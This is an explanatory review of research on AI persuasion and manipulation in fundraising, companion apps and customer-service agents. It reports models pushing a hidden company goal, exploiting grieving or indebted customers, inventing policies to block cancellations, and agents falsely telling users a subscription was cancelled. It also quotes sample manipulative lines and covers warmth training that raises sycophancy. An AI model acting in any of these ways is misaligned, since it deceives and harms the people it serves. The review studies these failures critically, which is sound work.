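Donating, unlike choosing a free book, means giving up money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared an AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants had a typed conversation with a canvasser, the AI, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The conversations typically lasted ten minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

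The canvassers had strong financial incentives, earning £140 an hour and competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13 pence more each. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of either conversation.

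The contest probably favoured the AI, because canvassers presumably work mostly by talking and the chat software prevented them from pasting in prepared answers. The money was also a small windfall, so an appeal for a monthly gift from someone's own bank account might have a different result.

That the effect fades is only partly reassuring for customers, because a company needs them to agree only once, whereas a political campaign needs people to stay persuaded until election day. A customer who signs a twelve-month contract during the call will still be paying for it long after the persuasion has worn off.

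### Information or emotion

An AI can supply facts and sympathy in the same message, so the amounts raised do not show which persuaded people. The best evidence that facts persuade people comes from three other experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI and human persuaders argued about British political issues. The AI was more persuasive than every human group, including elite debaters, some of them world champions. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

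The researchers then restricted the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. It was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had since been coached, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people changed their minds. Accuracy seemed to matter less, since counting only the accurate claims predicted these changes less well, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

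Hackenburg and colleagues imposed the speed and length limits at random, so the limits did reduce persuasion. The evidence linking persuasion to the number of claims is weaker, because it is only a correlation between group averages. The limits also lowered ratings of how understanding and enjoyable the AI was by six or seven points out of 100, and ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points. The loss of information is the likelier explanation for the drop in persuasion, but the loss of warmth may also have contributed.

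An argument about policy may also work differently from an appeal for money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two earlier experiments in which AI tried to change people's attitudes and to get them to sign real petitions and give to charity. Supplying information drove the changes in attitude, but the researchers found no evidence that it drove signing or giving. The AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated. The Save the Children experiment did not include an AI restricted to human speed, so it cannot show whether the volume of information brought in the donations.

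The donors rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven methods of persuasion that the researchers asked about, including "emotional activation", helping people to plan their donation and making them expect to regret not giving. They also found the AI more empathetic. These ratings could be evidence that emotion influenced the donors, but the AI's instructions covered only one of the seven methods, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Someone who has just decided to give may rate the conversation highly on every method.

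The distinction is also blurred in practice. For example, a statement of what a pound will buy for a sick child is a checkable fact, but it is likely to move people too.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) directly varied a chatbot's emotional style. Their 360 participants, living in the EU or the UK, spent three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. The chatbot's eight personalities combined optimism or pessimism, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals.

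Donations did not differ significantly between emotional and rational appeals, or across the eight chatbot personalities as a whole. Pessimistic chatbots left people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and less competent. They still tended to collect slightly more money, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

This is fairly weak evidence that emotion makes no difference. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. The emotional and rational versions were also less distinct than the researchers wanted. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked to a pessimistic, rational chatbot recognised it as rational. And every version asked for money, so the experiment compared styles of appeal but did not measure the effect of any appeal against making none.

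Genç and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more gave more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. This does not show that a more trustworthy manner would raise donations or sales. Participants rated their trust after deciding what to give, so generous ones may have been justifying their decision. People who care about animals may also be more likely both to trust a wildlife chatbot and to give more. In addition, the pessimistic chatbots lowered trust without lowering donations.

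Salvi and colleagues sorted the sales techniques in 1,207 persuasive bookshop chats into eleven kinds. Three language models labelled them, and a technique counted only when all three agreed. The most common kind was glowing language, which covers superlatives, emotional words and phrases such as "must-read". It appeared in descriptions of sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than in descriptions of other books.

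Yet chats in which the assistant favoured the sponsored book more heavily with glowing language were no likelier to end with someone choosing it. Three other techniques did predict the choice:

- **Caveats about the other books.** A chat in which every unsponsored book came with a warning, and no sponsored book did, was about 21 points likelier to succeed than one that treated them alike.
- **Flat descriptions of the other books**, which gave no reason to be interested in them, were worth about 19 points on the same measure.
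- **Tying the sponsored book to the customer's stated tastes** was worth about 12 points.

A separate dictionary-based score for emotional tone predicted nothing. Much of the measurable persuasion therefore came from playing down the merits of the alternatives, and little of it came from emotion.

That result also has limits. Nearly every pitch for a sponsored book contained glowing language, so there were few chats without it for comparison, and the category does not separate emotional appeals from ordinary hype. The models also chose their techniques to suit each conversation. A customer who describes her tastes in detail gives the assistant more information for personalising its pitch, but she may be easier to please anyway, which would make personalisation look more effective than it is.

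Taken together, the evidence suggests that agents steer customers more through information and selective description than through emotional language. It is not conclusive, because none of these teams gave people the same facts at the same length with and without the emotion, and none studied guilt, fear or urgency aimed at a customer who is trying to leave. But if much of the steering comes from underselling an option, a supervisor who listens only for excessive sympathy will miss it. On Mrs Lowther's call, it might come in a lukewarm sentence such as "You can cancel, although some people do find they miss it."

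### When the subject has to come up first

Someone who opens a chat about books has already raised the subject the assistant will try to persuade them about. But people often call customer service about a fault when the company also wants to sell them insurance. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of opportunistic persuasion, though on a political question.

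Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

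Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income, the hints would have shifted support by about one percentage point and the conversation by 21.

The chatbot had few openings to mention basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to get people talking about economics. Even among people who received at least one hint, the estimated effect was only 0.068, perhaps because the hints were so brief. The relevant sentences typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

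A side experiment supports this explanation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and opinions moved by 0.168, about five times as much as in the main experiment.

Users of the modified chatbot were also slightly more likely than users of the unmodified one to think their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it any less during the study, but they were being paid to use it.

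These results are consistent with the bookshop experiment, where even covert persuasion doubled the rate expected by chance. The shoppers had asked about books, probably had no firm opinion of the ones on display, and chose within minutes. Customers on a sales or cancellation call have also raised the subject themselves and also decide within minutes, so the bookshop experiment is probably the better guide to those calls. The weak effects that Velez and colleagues found are more relevant to a banking assistant that slips mentions of a savings product into months of answers about balances. A company that tried this might irritate its customers and gain very little.

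### Persuasion by voice

All of these experiments used text. There appears to be no published experiment on whether a voice agent changes what customers buy or give, so effects over the phone can only be inferred. This is a serious gap because so many people still phone companies.

If the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it supplies, that advantage should be smaller on the phone. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes, and few callers would listen that long. The restricted AI in the political experiments wrote about 55 words per message, closer to what a caller would tolerate, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A phone agent might therefore be about as persuasive as a very good human. It would still be valuable to a company because it could take every call at once.

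A warm voice could make up some of the difference, but research on human persuaders gives little reason to expect a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies which found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and that attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. A warm voice might still help indirectly. Fang and colleagues found longer conversations with an engaging voice, which would give a sales agent more time to persuade the customer.

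Underselling is also harder to catch by phone. In a chat window, Mrs Lowther could scroll back and compare what the agent had written about each of her three options. On a call, she would have to remember what it had said, three weeks after her husband's death and while the agent waited for an answer.

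## Emotional pressure on customers who want to leave

A customer who calls to cancel has usually made up their mind, unlike the people in the bookshop and fundraising experiments, so an agent with a retention target must change it. An obvious way to try is to appeal to guilt, fear or urgency. The most direct evidence comes from companion apps, several of which make such appeals when people say goodbye. Researchers have tested service agents only on simulated customers, and the results suggest that some language models would press customers to stay while others would apply little pressure.

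### Why leaving invites pressure

In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas, who also studied attachment to AI companions, calls a goodbye a voluntary signal that the user is about to leave. A company whose app earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment to delay the user.

Most users of companion apps close the app without saying goodbye. Depending on the data set, 11% to 20% said an explicit goodbye, although on some apps more than half did so after longer conversations. But a customer who has to cancel through an agent always has to say that they want to leave. The company also knows what it could lose, which in Mrs Lowther's case is eight months of a full sports package and perhaps years of renewals.

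Customers' good manners also help the company keep them talking. People tend to leave a conversation in stages, giving a reason, saying thank you and answering any last question, and many do the same with software. In one of De Freitas's experiments, a participant whose chatbot kept pleading for companionship reassured it and added, "You take care of yourself too."

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

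*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes several experiments and an audit of six leading companion apps. For the audit, the team had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app, and then send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app and sorted the 1,200 replies to the goodbyes by hand.

The table shows the six tactics the team found. The last two columns come from later experiments in which people received the same kinds of replies.

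| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages from the user | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | (for comparison) | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 (not significant) |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
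| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 (not significant) |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on regardless | 3% | not tested | not tested |

Five of the six apps used at least one tactic in an average of 37.4% of their replies, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a mental health and wellness app called Flourish, used none. Including it would lower the average to about 31%.

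Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without emotional pressure. Its makers' aims are a plausible reason, but one app is too little evidence to confirm this. The audit also cannot show whether the other companies wrote these replies deliberately or whether their models learned them from training that rewarded long conversations.

### Why people stayed

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built. The software then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. All five manipulative messages kept people in the chat longer than the plain goodbye did.

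The most effective tactic was to hint that something was still to come, as in "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The team reports an increase in engagement of up to 14-fold, and the average message counts in this experiment give a slightly higher multiple. The multiple is so large partly because people did almost nothing after a plain goodbye. They stayed for 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds after the hint.

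Participants also rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after each of the five replies, but not the extra time, probably because people sent a quick protest and then left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In 43% the user answered politely, and in 75% the user repeated that they were leaving.

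These results are stronger evidence that an app can delay people than that it can change their minds. The study told participants to leave, so they had not made that choice themselves. The hint also left the conversation unfinished, while the plain goodbye closed it, so any unfinished remark might have drawn a reply.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. This finding is the most relevant to customer service because it suggests that the tactic does not depend on a relationship. However, De Freitas reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting when they think the chatbot is trying to manipulate them.

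In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. As the table shows, neediness and restraint made them much more inclined to quit and more inclined to criticise the app to others. The hint had no significant effect on either rating. If actual customers react similarly, a company that monitors complaints and cancellations will notice the harm from neediness and restraint but may not notice any from the hint, the tactic that keeps people longest. These were only stated intentions, though, from people who had read a few lines.

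### Eight cues, with and without instructions

Akbulut and colleagues controlled a model's instructions, so their study shows how much pressure comes from those instructions and how much from simply having a goal. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and asked each to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side.

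In one version, the system prompt instructed the model to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, the prompt gave only the goal and instructed the model not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The researchers looked for eight cues, listed here with invented lines from a cancellation call.

| Cue | What it does | How it might sound |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes people feel they are behaving badly | "After fifteen years, you'd leave just like that?" |
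| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or makes one up | "Without broadband, how would you call for help?" |
| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a time limit or a shortage | "This price disappears when you hang up." |
| False promise | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | "Stay, and your bill will never go up again." |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses people to do what others do | "Everyone in your street has kept the package." |
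| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines trust in other people and sources | "I wouldn't believe those comparison websites." |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermines trust in one's own memory or judgement | "Are you sure that's what your husband agreed?" |
| Othering and maligning | Casts some group as bad or to blame | "Those other providers prey on widows." |

The team counted cues only in the conversations about public policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering.

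The 8.8% figure is the most relevant to customer service, because an agent with a retention target also has a goal but no instructions to manipulate. The figure counts single responses, so the share of conversations with manipulative cues would be higher. If cues were spread at random, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would make the true share lower.

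A separate set of conversations with simulated participants suggests that having a covert goal produces much of the pressure. The model used cues in 1.9% of responses when its only task was to help someone decide, and in 22.3% when it had a covert goal. Rates were higher with simulated participants than with real ones, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than their exact values.

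These counts are approximate. A second language model made them, and it agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with ordinary raters on only 57% of borderline ones. There may also be more opportunities to use fear and blame in a political argument than in a call about broadband.

### More cues, but not always more effect

Instructing the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its responses with manipulative cues in the policy conversations, but made little difference to what people did. Afterwards, 40% of participants were willing to sign a petition when the model had been told to manipulate them, 39% when it had been given only the goal, and 34% when they had read the cards instead. The difference between the two AI versions was not statistically significant.

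On the other topics, the instructions sometimes made the model more persuasive. With the instructions, 55% of people who had preferred the other health supplement switched to the one the model was promoting, compared with 41% without them. In the investment task, the instructions made people somewhat more likely to commit further to a fund they already preferred, but no more likely to switch funds. The team did not count cues in these conversations, so something other than the cues may have caused these effects.

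The number of cues is a poor guide to their effect, perhaps partly because some of them backfire. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour, while those that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to change beliefs. These are weak correlations from an exploratory analysis, and a model may use guilt because someone is already resisting. But the companion experiments also suggest that guilt works poorly, since needy replies mainly annoyed people. It may also be that people are persuaded mostly by information, as they were in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so adding a guilt appeal to a well-argued message changes little.

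Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm and outcome harm separately, using the frequency of cues as a proxy for the first and changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for the second. The second proxy is rougher because people can change their minds for the better and because researchers cannot ethically do participants real damage.

Outcome harm is easier to see in a cancellation, where it includes every month that a customer pays for after trying to leave. It can also occur without manipulative cues. An agent could cost Mrs Lowther hundreds of pounds just by never processing her request.

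### From goodbyes to cancellations

A broadband company's agent is unlikely to say "I exist solely for you", but it might say "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", because that closely resembles an ordinary retention offer. Unlike a companion's selfie, the offer may be worth hearing. A fair agent would state it at once and cancel if the customer declined. Making her wait to hear it would exploit her curiosity. A customer who gives in may pay for another year, while Jessie's users lost a minute or two.

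Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested assistants in a setting much closer to customer service. They wrote 540 everyday scenarios in which a customer asks a company's chat assistant to help choose between two options. They first recorded which option each of 15 models recommended, then made promoting the other option the company's hidden goal. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. One model recommended the refund every time until the prompt told it to promote the voucher. It then cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

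Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option. In nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 14% without a goal to 54% with one. In three Gemini models, the share reached around 90%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never complied.

The researchers also compared customers who revealed a vulnerability with customers who said the opposite, such as "I feel calm about this". When given a company goal, 12 of the 15 models were more likely to exploit customers who expressed distress or money worries. In the open-source models, distress raised the rate of exploitation by about 7 percentage points and money worries raised it by about 10. Overall, customers who said they had nobody to talk to were not exploited more than others.

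When models did exploit distress, they usually promised emotional relief. An agent might tell Mrs Lowther that keeping everything as it is would mean one less thing to worry about. This is kind and may be true, but it uses her grief as a reason for her to keep paying. Jiang and colleagues tested single replies to invented customers, so their results don't show whether anyone would have given in. In every test, the goal also conflicted with what the model itself would have advised. Not all selling involves that conflict, but a retention target does when the customer would be better off leaving.

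An agent can also keep a customer by misstating the rules. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports tests of 18 models in eight kinds of service work, including subscription cancellation and debt collection. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew what the customer was entitled to. They then gave it a business reason to prefer a different outcome, without telling it to lie.

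Some models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made almost no false claims. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in slightly more than half of the cases where the customer was in the right. When models lied about subscriptions, 95% of the lies involved an invented policy and 90% involved what the researchers call coercion. Both figures include lies from tests in which the prompt ordered the model to lie, so they don't measure how often a sales target alone would lead to such lies.

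An AI sales agent may also keep selling after a customer has said no. *Sell More, Play Less*, a 2026 test of AI selling, gives an example in which a simulated customer says they will think about a fitness product. The assistant offers a limited-time discount, mentions other hesitant customers who ended up happy, then says "no pressure" just before warning that stock is limited. The customer asks it to stop messaging, and the test lowers the assistant's score. This is a single example chosen to illustrate a failure, but each message would look fairly harmless to a supervisor who read it on its own.

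### Debt collection

Debt collection differs from cancellation because the person cannot end the relationship by saying goodbye, and the company may have a legitimate claim to the money. It is included here because researchers have tested AI on actual borrowers. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans, partly through a randomised experiment. AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers. Having humans take over six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

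Choi and colleagues point to the AI's weaker ability to extract promises that feel binding. If people feel little obligation to software, an agent may be worse than a human at making them feel guilty about cancelling. This fits the companion experiments, where guilt did not explain why people stayed. However, the AI callers predate today's agents, so the gap may have narrowed. A borrower who doesn't feel bound by a promise to a machine may still believe what it says about court action or extra fees. In the tests of deception, 63% of the models' lies about debt included false facts.

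### Compared with human retention desks

Long before they used AI, companies pressured customers to stay. An AI agent's script may come directly from human calls, as it did in the telesales project by Kaewtawee and colleagues. If a company copied its most successful retention staff and they relied on guilt, the agent could use the same tactic on every call.

Human employees don't always follow the script. One may drop it out of sympathy for the customer, while another who is short of a monthly target may push harder than it allows. An agent removes some of this variation, which helps customers if the instructions are good and harms them if they are bad. It also lets a company test many versions of an offer and keep whichever retains the most people, which could produce a manipulative script even if nobody decided to write one.

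The fair comparison for an AI agent is with the employees it replaces, some of whom may pressure customers more than it does. It is unclear whether humans or AI agents apply more pressure overall, because nobody seems to have published a count of manipulative cues in human and AI retention calls at the same company.

Some customers may avoid the call by having a personal AI agent cancel for them. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that try to cancel subscriptions while the company obstructs them with retention offers, pauses and exit surveys. When the user's instructions ruled out such offers, none of 17 models accepted a discount or a pause in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, some models treated a request to cancel as leaving room for a deal. The subscription stayed active in 440 obstructed attempts, and in 184 of these the agent told the user that it had cancelled the subscription.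 More than half of those false reports came from one very small model, and nine of the 17 models cancelled every time.

### The missing audit

Nobody seems to have published an audit of live service agents like the one of companion apps. Such an audit would be harder to carry out, because testers would need real accounts with something to cancel, and many of the conversations would take place by phone. Companies have recordings of those conversations but little reason to publish them.

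Researchers have begun to automate similar work on websites. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tests whether AI agents can go through the online portals where people request their personal data from companies and identify designs that obstruct or mislead users. The agents must record web addresses and wording so that a person can check each finding. An audit of cancellation agents could use much the same method. It would need to record how many times the cancellation agent made an offer after a clear refusal, which of the eight cues it used, and whether the contract actually ended.

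## Why friendlier agents give more wrong answers

An agent can mislead customers even without a sales target. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that five language models made more mistakes after being trained to sound friendlier. The models also became more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. Other researchers dispute how much of the effect comes from warmth itself, and some 2026 models can be both kind and fairly accurate when instructed to be both.

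### Five models, before and after

Warmth training means further training a language model on answers rewritten to sound friendlier. Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies with more empathy, informality and validation, without changing the facts. They then trained GPT-4o itself and four open models of different sizes on the rewritten replies.

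The team asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions, all of which had clear right answers. The questions came from four standard test sets covering trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation such as conspiracy theories, and medical exam problems reworded as if the user were asking about a relative.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. When questions were asked plainly, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with the largest rise for medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest for trivia (4.9). The University of Oxford and the paper's abstract both put the rise at 10 to 30 points. The university's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes how two models responded to a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied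 that he had died in Berlin. The warm one began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and suggested that declassified documents supported the escape.

Customers often mention how they feel or what they believe. The researchers imitated this by adding a sentence to each question, such as an expression of sadness or "I think the answer is London".

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
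|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The two rows on false beliefs come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, so the effect of emotion came mainly from sadness.

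### Whether warmth is the cause

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in the error rate from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

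In the most informative check, three of the models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If the conversations or the training process had caused the friendlier models' extra errors, the cold models should have shown a similar increase.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this leaves out an obvious comparison with models trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They made that comparison on three small models, using a larger set of the same kind of conversations. The models trained on unaltered replies often deteriorated as much as the warm ones, or more. One model's mathematics score fell 27 points after training on unaltered replies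 and 23 after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between the long chats used for training and the short factual questions used for testing.

This objection is serious, but it does not fully rule out warmth as a cause. The mismatch cannot explain why the cold models in the first study stayed so much more accurate than the warm ones. In Shi and colleagues' own results, two of the three models lost more accuracy on trivia after warm training than after training on unaltered replies (6 points versus 2, and 9 versus 5).

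The researchers also trained models on examples that resembled the test questions. These models mostly kept their general accuracy, even when their replies were warm. But all three warm models scored 9 to 23 points lower than the originals on a test of whether a model under pressure sticks to what it otherwise says is true. That test has only 125 questions, and this round of training included no comparison model with an unaltered tone. Still, of the researchers' tests, it most closely resembles a conversation with a customer who insists on something false.

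### Instructions to be warm

A company that wants a friendlier agent will usually change its system prompt, as the telesales team did, because that is much easier than training a model. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore gave three of the original models the same warmth instructions as a prompt. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did after training. But when users stated false beliefs, performance dropped by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

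Shi and colleagues found that the effect of a warm prompt on accuracy depends on the model and the task. One warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. On a small Llama model, the same prompt halved accuracy in medical reasoning but raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a longer prompt led the model to reason more carefully. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on trivia with a prompt that asked it to be warm only about emotional content and direct about facts.

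*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of agreeable personas in 13 fairly small open models, also found that some models became much more sycophantic while others barely changed. A company therefore cannot tell from published averages how the instruction "be warm and empathetic" will affect its own agent.

### Why kindness and agreement go together

Language models learn from human writing, and people who want to seem kind often soften bad news, tell white lies or avoid contradicting someone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn these habits along with warm language. If so, training a model to use more warm phrases may also make it more likely to agree with the user.

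A second possible cause is the human feedback that developers use in training. If the people rating answers prefer a kind reply to a correct one, the model learns to favour harmony over accuracy. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet, but both fit the finding that warm models did worst with users who were sad or mistaken, the people a kind person would find hardest to correct.

### A refund that was never due

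Suppose the Lowthers' sports package costs £40 a month and Mr Lowther spent the last two months of his life in hospital. Mrs Lowther, in tears, tells the agent that the company owes her £80 because nobody watched it, but the contract doesn't allow a refund for that.

A warm agent might reply, "I'm so sorry. You're right, you shouldn't have to pay for channels nobody watched. We'll get that £80 back to you." The customer is relieved and plans her month around the money. When it fails to arrive, she has to ring again and argue about a promise she cannot prove was made. The company may also be liable for the promise.

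An accurate reply can be just as gentle: "I'm so sorry. The contract doesn't allow refunds for months when nobody was watching, so I can't promise you that £80. I can end the sports package today and ask a colleague whether they'd make an exception."

Her message combines an emotion with a false belief, which produced the widest gap in the table. That 12-point gap may not apply to a warm agent handling her refund, because the five models date from 2024, the questions were medical and factual, and nobody tested live customer service. The models also answered from memory, whereas a service agent can look up the contract, which should prevent many errors if it does so before replying.

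Recent tests with simulated customers suggest that agents do not always check first. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to airlines, hotels, shops and other companies. Agents often offered compensation before they understood what had gone wrong, and they handled complaints much better when they had all the customer's information at the start. One model offered about 40% more money than the best performer and still handled complaints less well. The customers in these scenarios had suffered genuine service failures, so the offers were not necessarily sycophantic. But an agent that offers money to calm people down before it has the facts would probably agree to Mrs Lowther's £80 as well.

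Access to company systems does not guarantee that an agent follows the rules either. Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) gave agents such access in *τ-Emotion-Bench* and had them help simulated customers who were angry, afraid, sad, disgusted or pleased. In some telecoms conditions, even the stronger group of models broke company policy about 91% of the time. Not all of these violations involved giving in to the customer, since some agents acted without the customer's confirmation. The main results also lack a comparison with unemotional customers, so emotion may not have caused the violations.

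Singh and colleagues found that empathetic replies were associated with slightly more success in some settings, particularly with sad customers, but with less success when customers were pleased and, for most groups of models, when they were afraid. Empathetic replies were also associated with more follow-up questions. These are only correlations, and agents may express more empathy in conversations that are already going badly.

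### Warmth and accuracy in newer models

OpenAI withdrew a 2025 personality update that had made ChatGPT overly flattering, as the company explains in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Later that year it made GPT-5 friendlier and said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

In late 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a trade-off between friendliness and avoiding sycophancy. It had its models continue conversations in which an earlier version might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5, which was trained to push back more, corrected course 37% of the time, while the friendlier Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. But testers sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive.

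The best evidence on 2026 models comes from Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. They tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a preferred answer, and scored sycophancy separately from whether the model properly acknowledged what the user had shared. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations designed to test for it. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test of only the first reply would miss them.

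Prompting Gemini to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy rate from 64% to 7%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge users' feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5% to 42%. The researchers then prompted four models to be both firm and proportionately warm. Sycophancy fell from 64% to 25% for Gemini and from 27% to 8% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model became colder. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the results show that much of the trade-off can be avoided without retraining a model.

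These rates are higher than a company should expect from ordinary customers, because the team designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured difficult ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives, and in 18% of those where the user pushed back. If the same pattern holds in customer service, Mrs Lowther is more likely to get a false promise when she repeats that the company owes her the money.

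Training can also help. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on invented conversations about relationships in which users pushed back, and it was sycophantic on that subject half as often as the previous version, though other changes between versions may have contributed. Shi and colleagues trained three models on examples that used a firm tone for resisting false claims and a warm one for emotional support. All three became less sycophantic, but some lost accuracy on other tests, and even the least sycophantic model gave sycophantic answers to about nine in ten of the questions designed to elicit them.

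### Why distressed customers bear more of the risk

Someone who is grieving, ill or in debt is more likely to sound sad and may be too tired to check an answer. A mistake can also do them more harm. If sympathy raises trust without improving the help, as Brun and colleagues found, it could make the mistake harder to spot.

The false belief may be one that works against the customer:

- **Bereavement.** A widow may assume that she must personally repay a loan that was in her husband's name alone. If the agent praises her for wanting to put things right, she may pay a debt that only his estate owes.
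- **Debt.** A man who has missed two payments may believe that a new loan will solve the problem. An agent that calls this "a really positive step" could leave him owing more, when he might have qualified for a payment plan.
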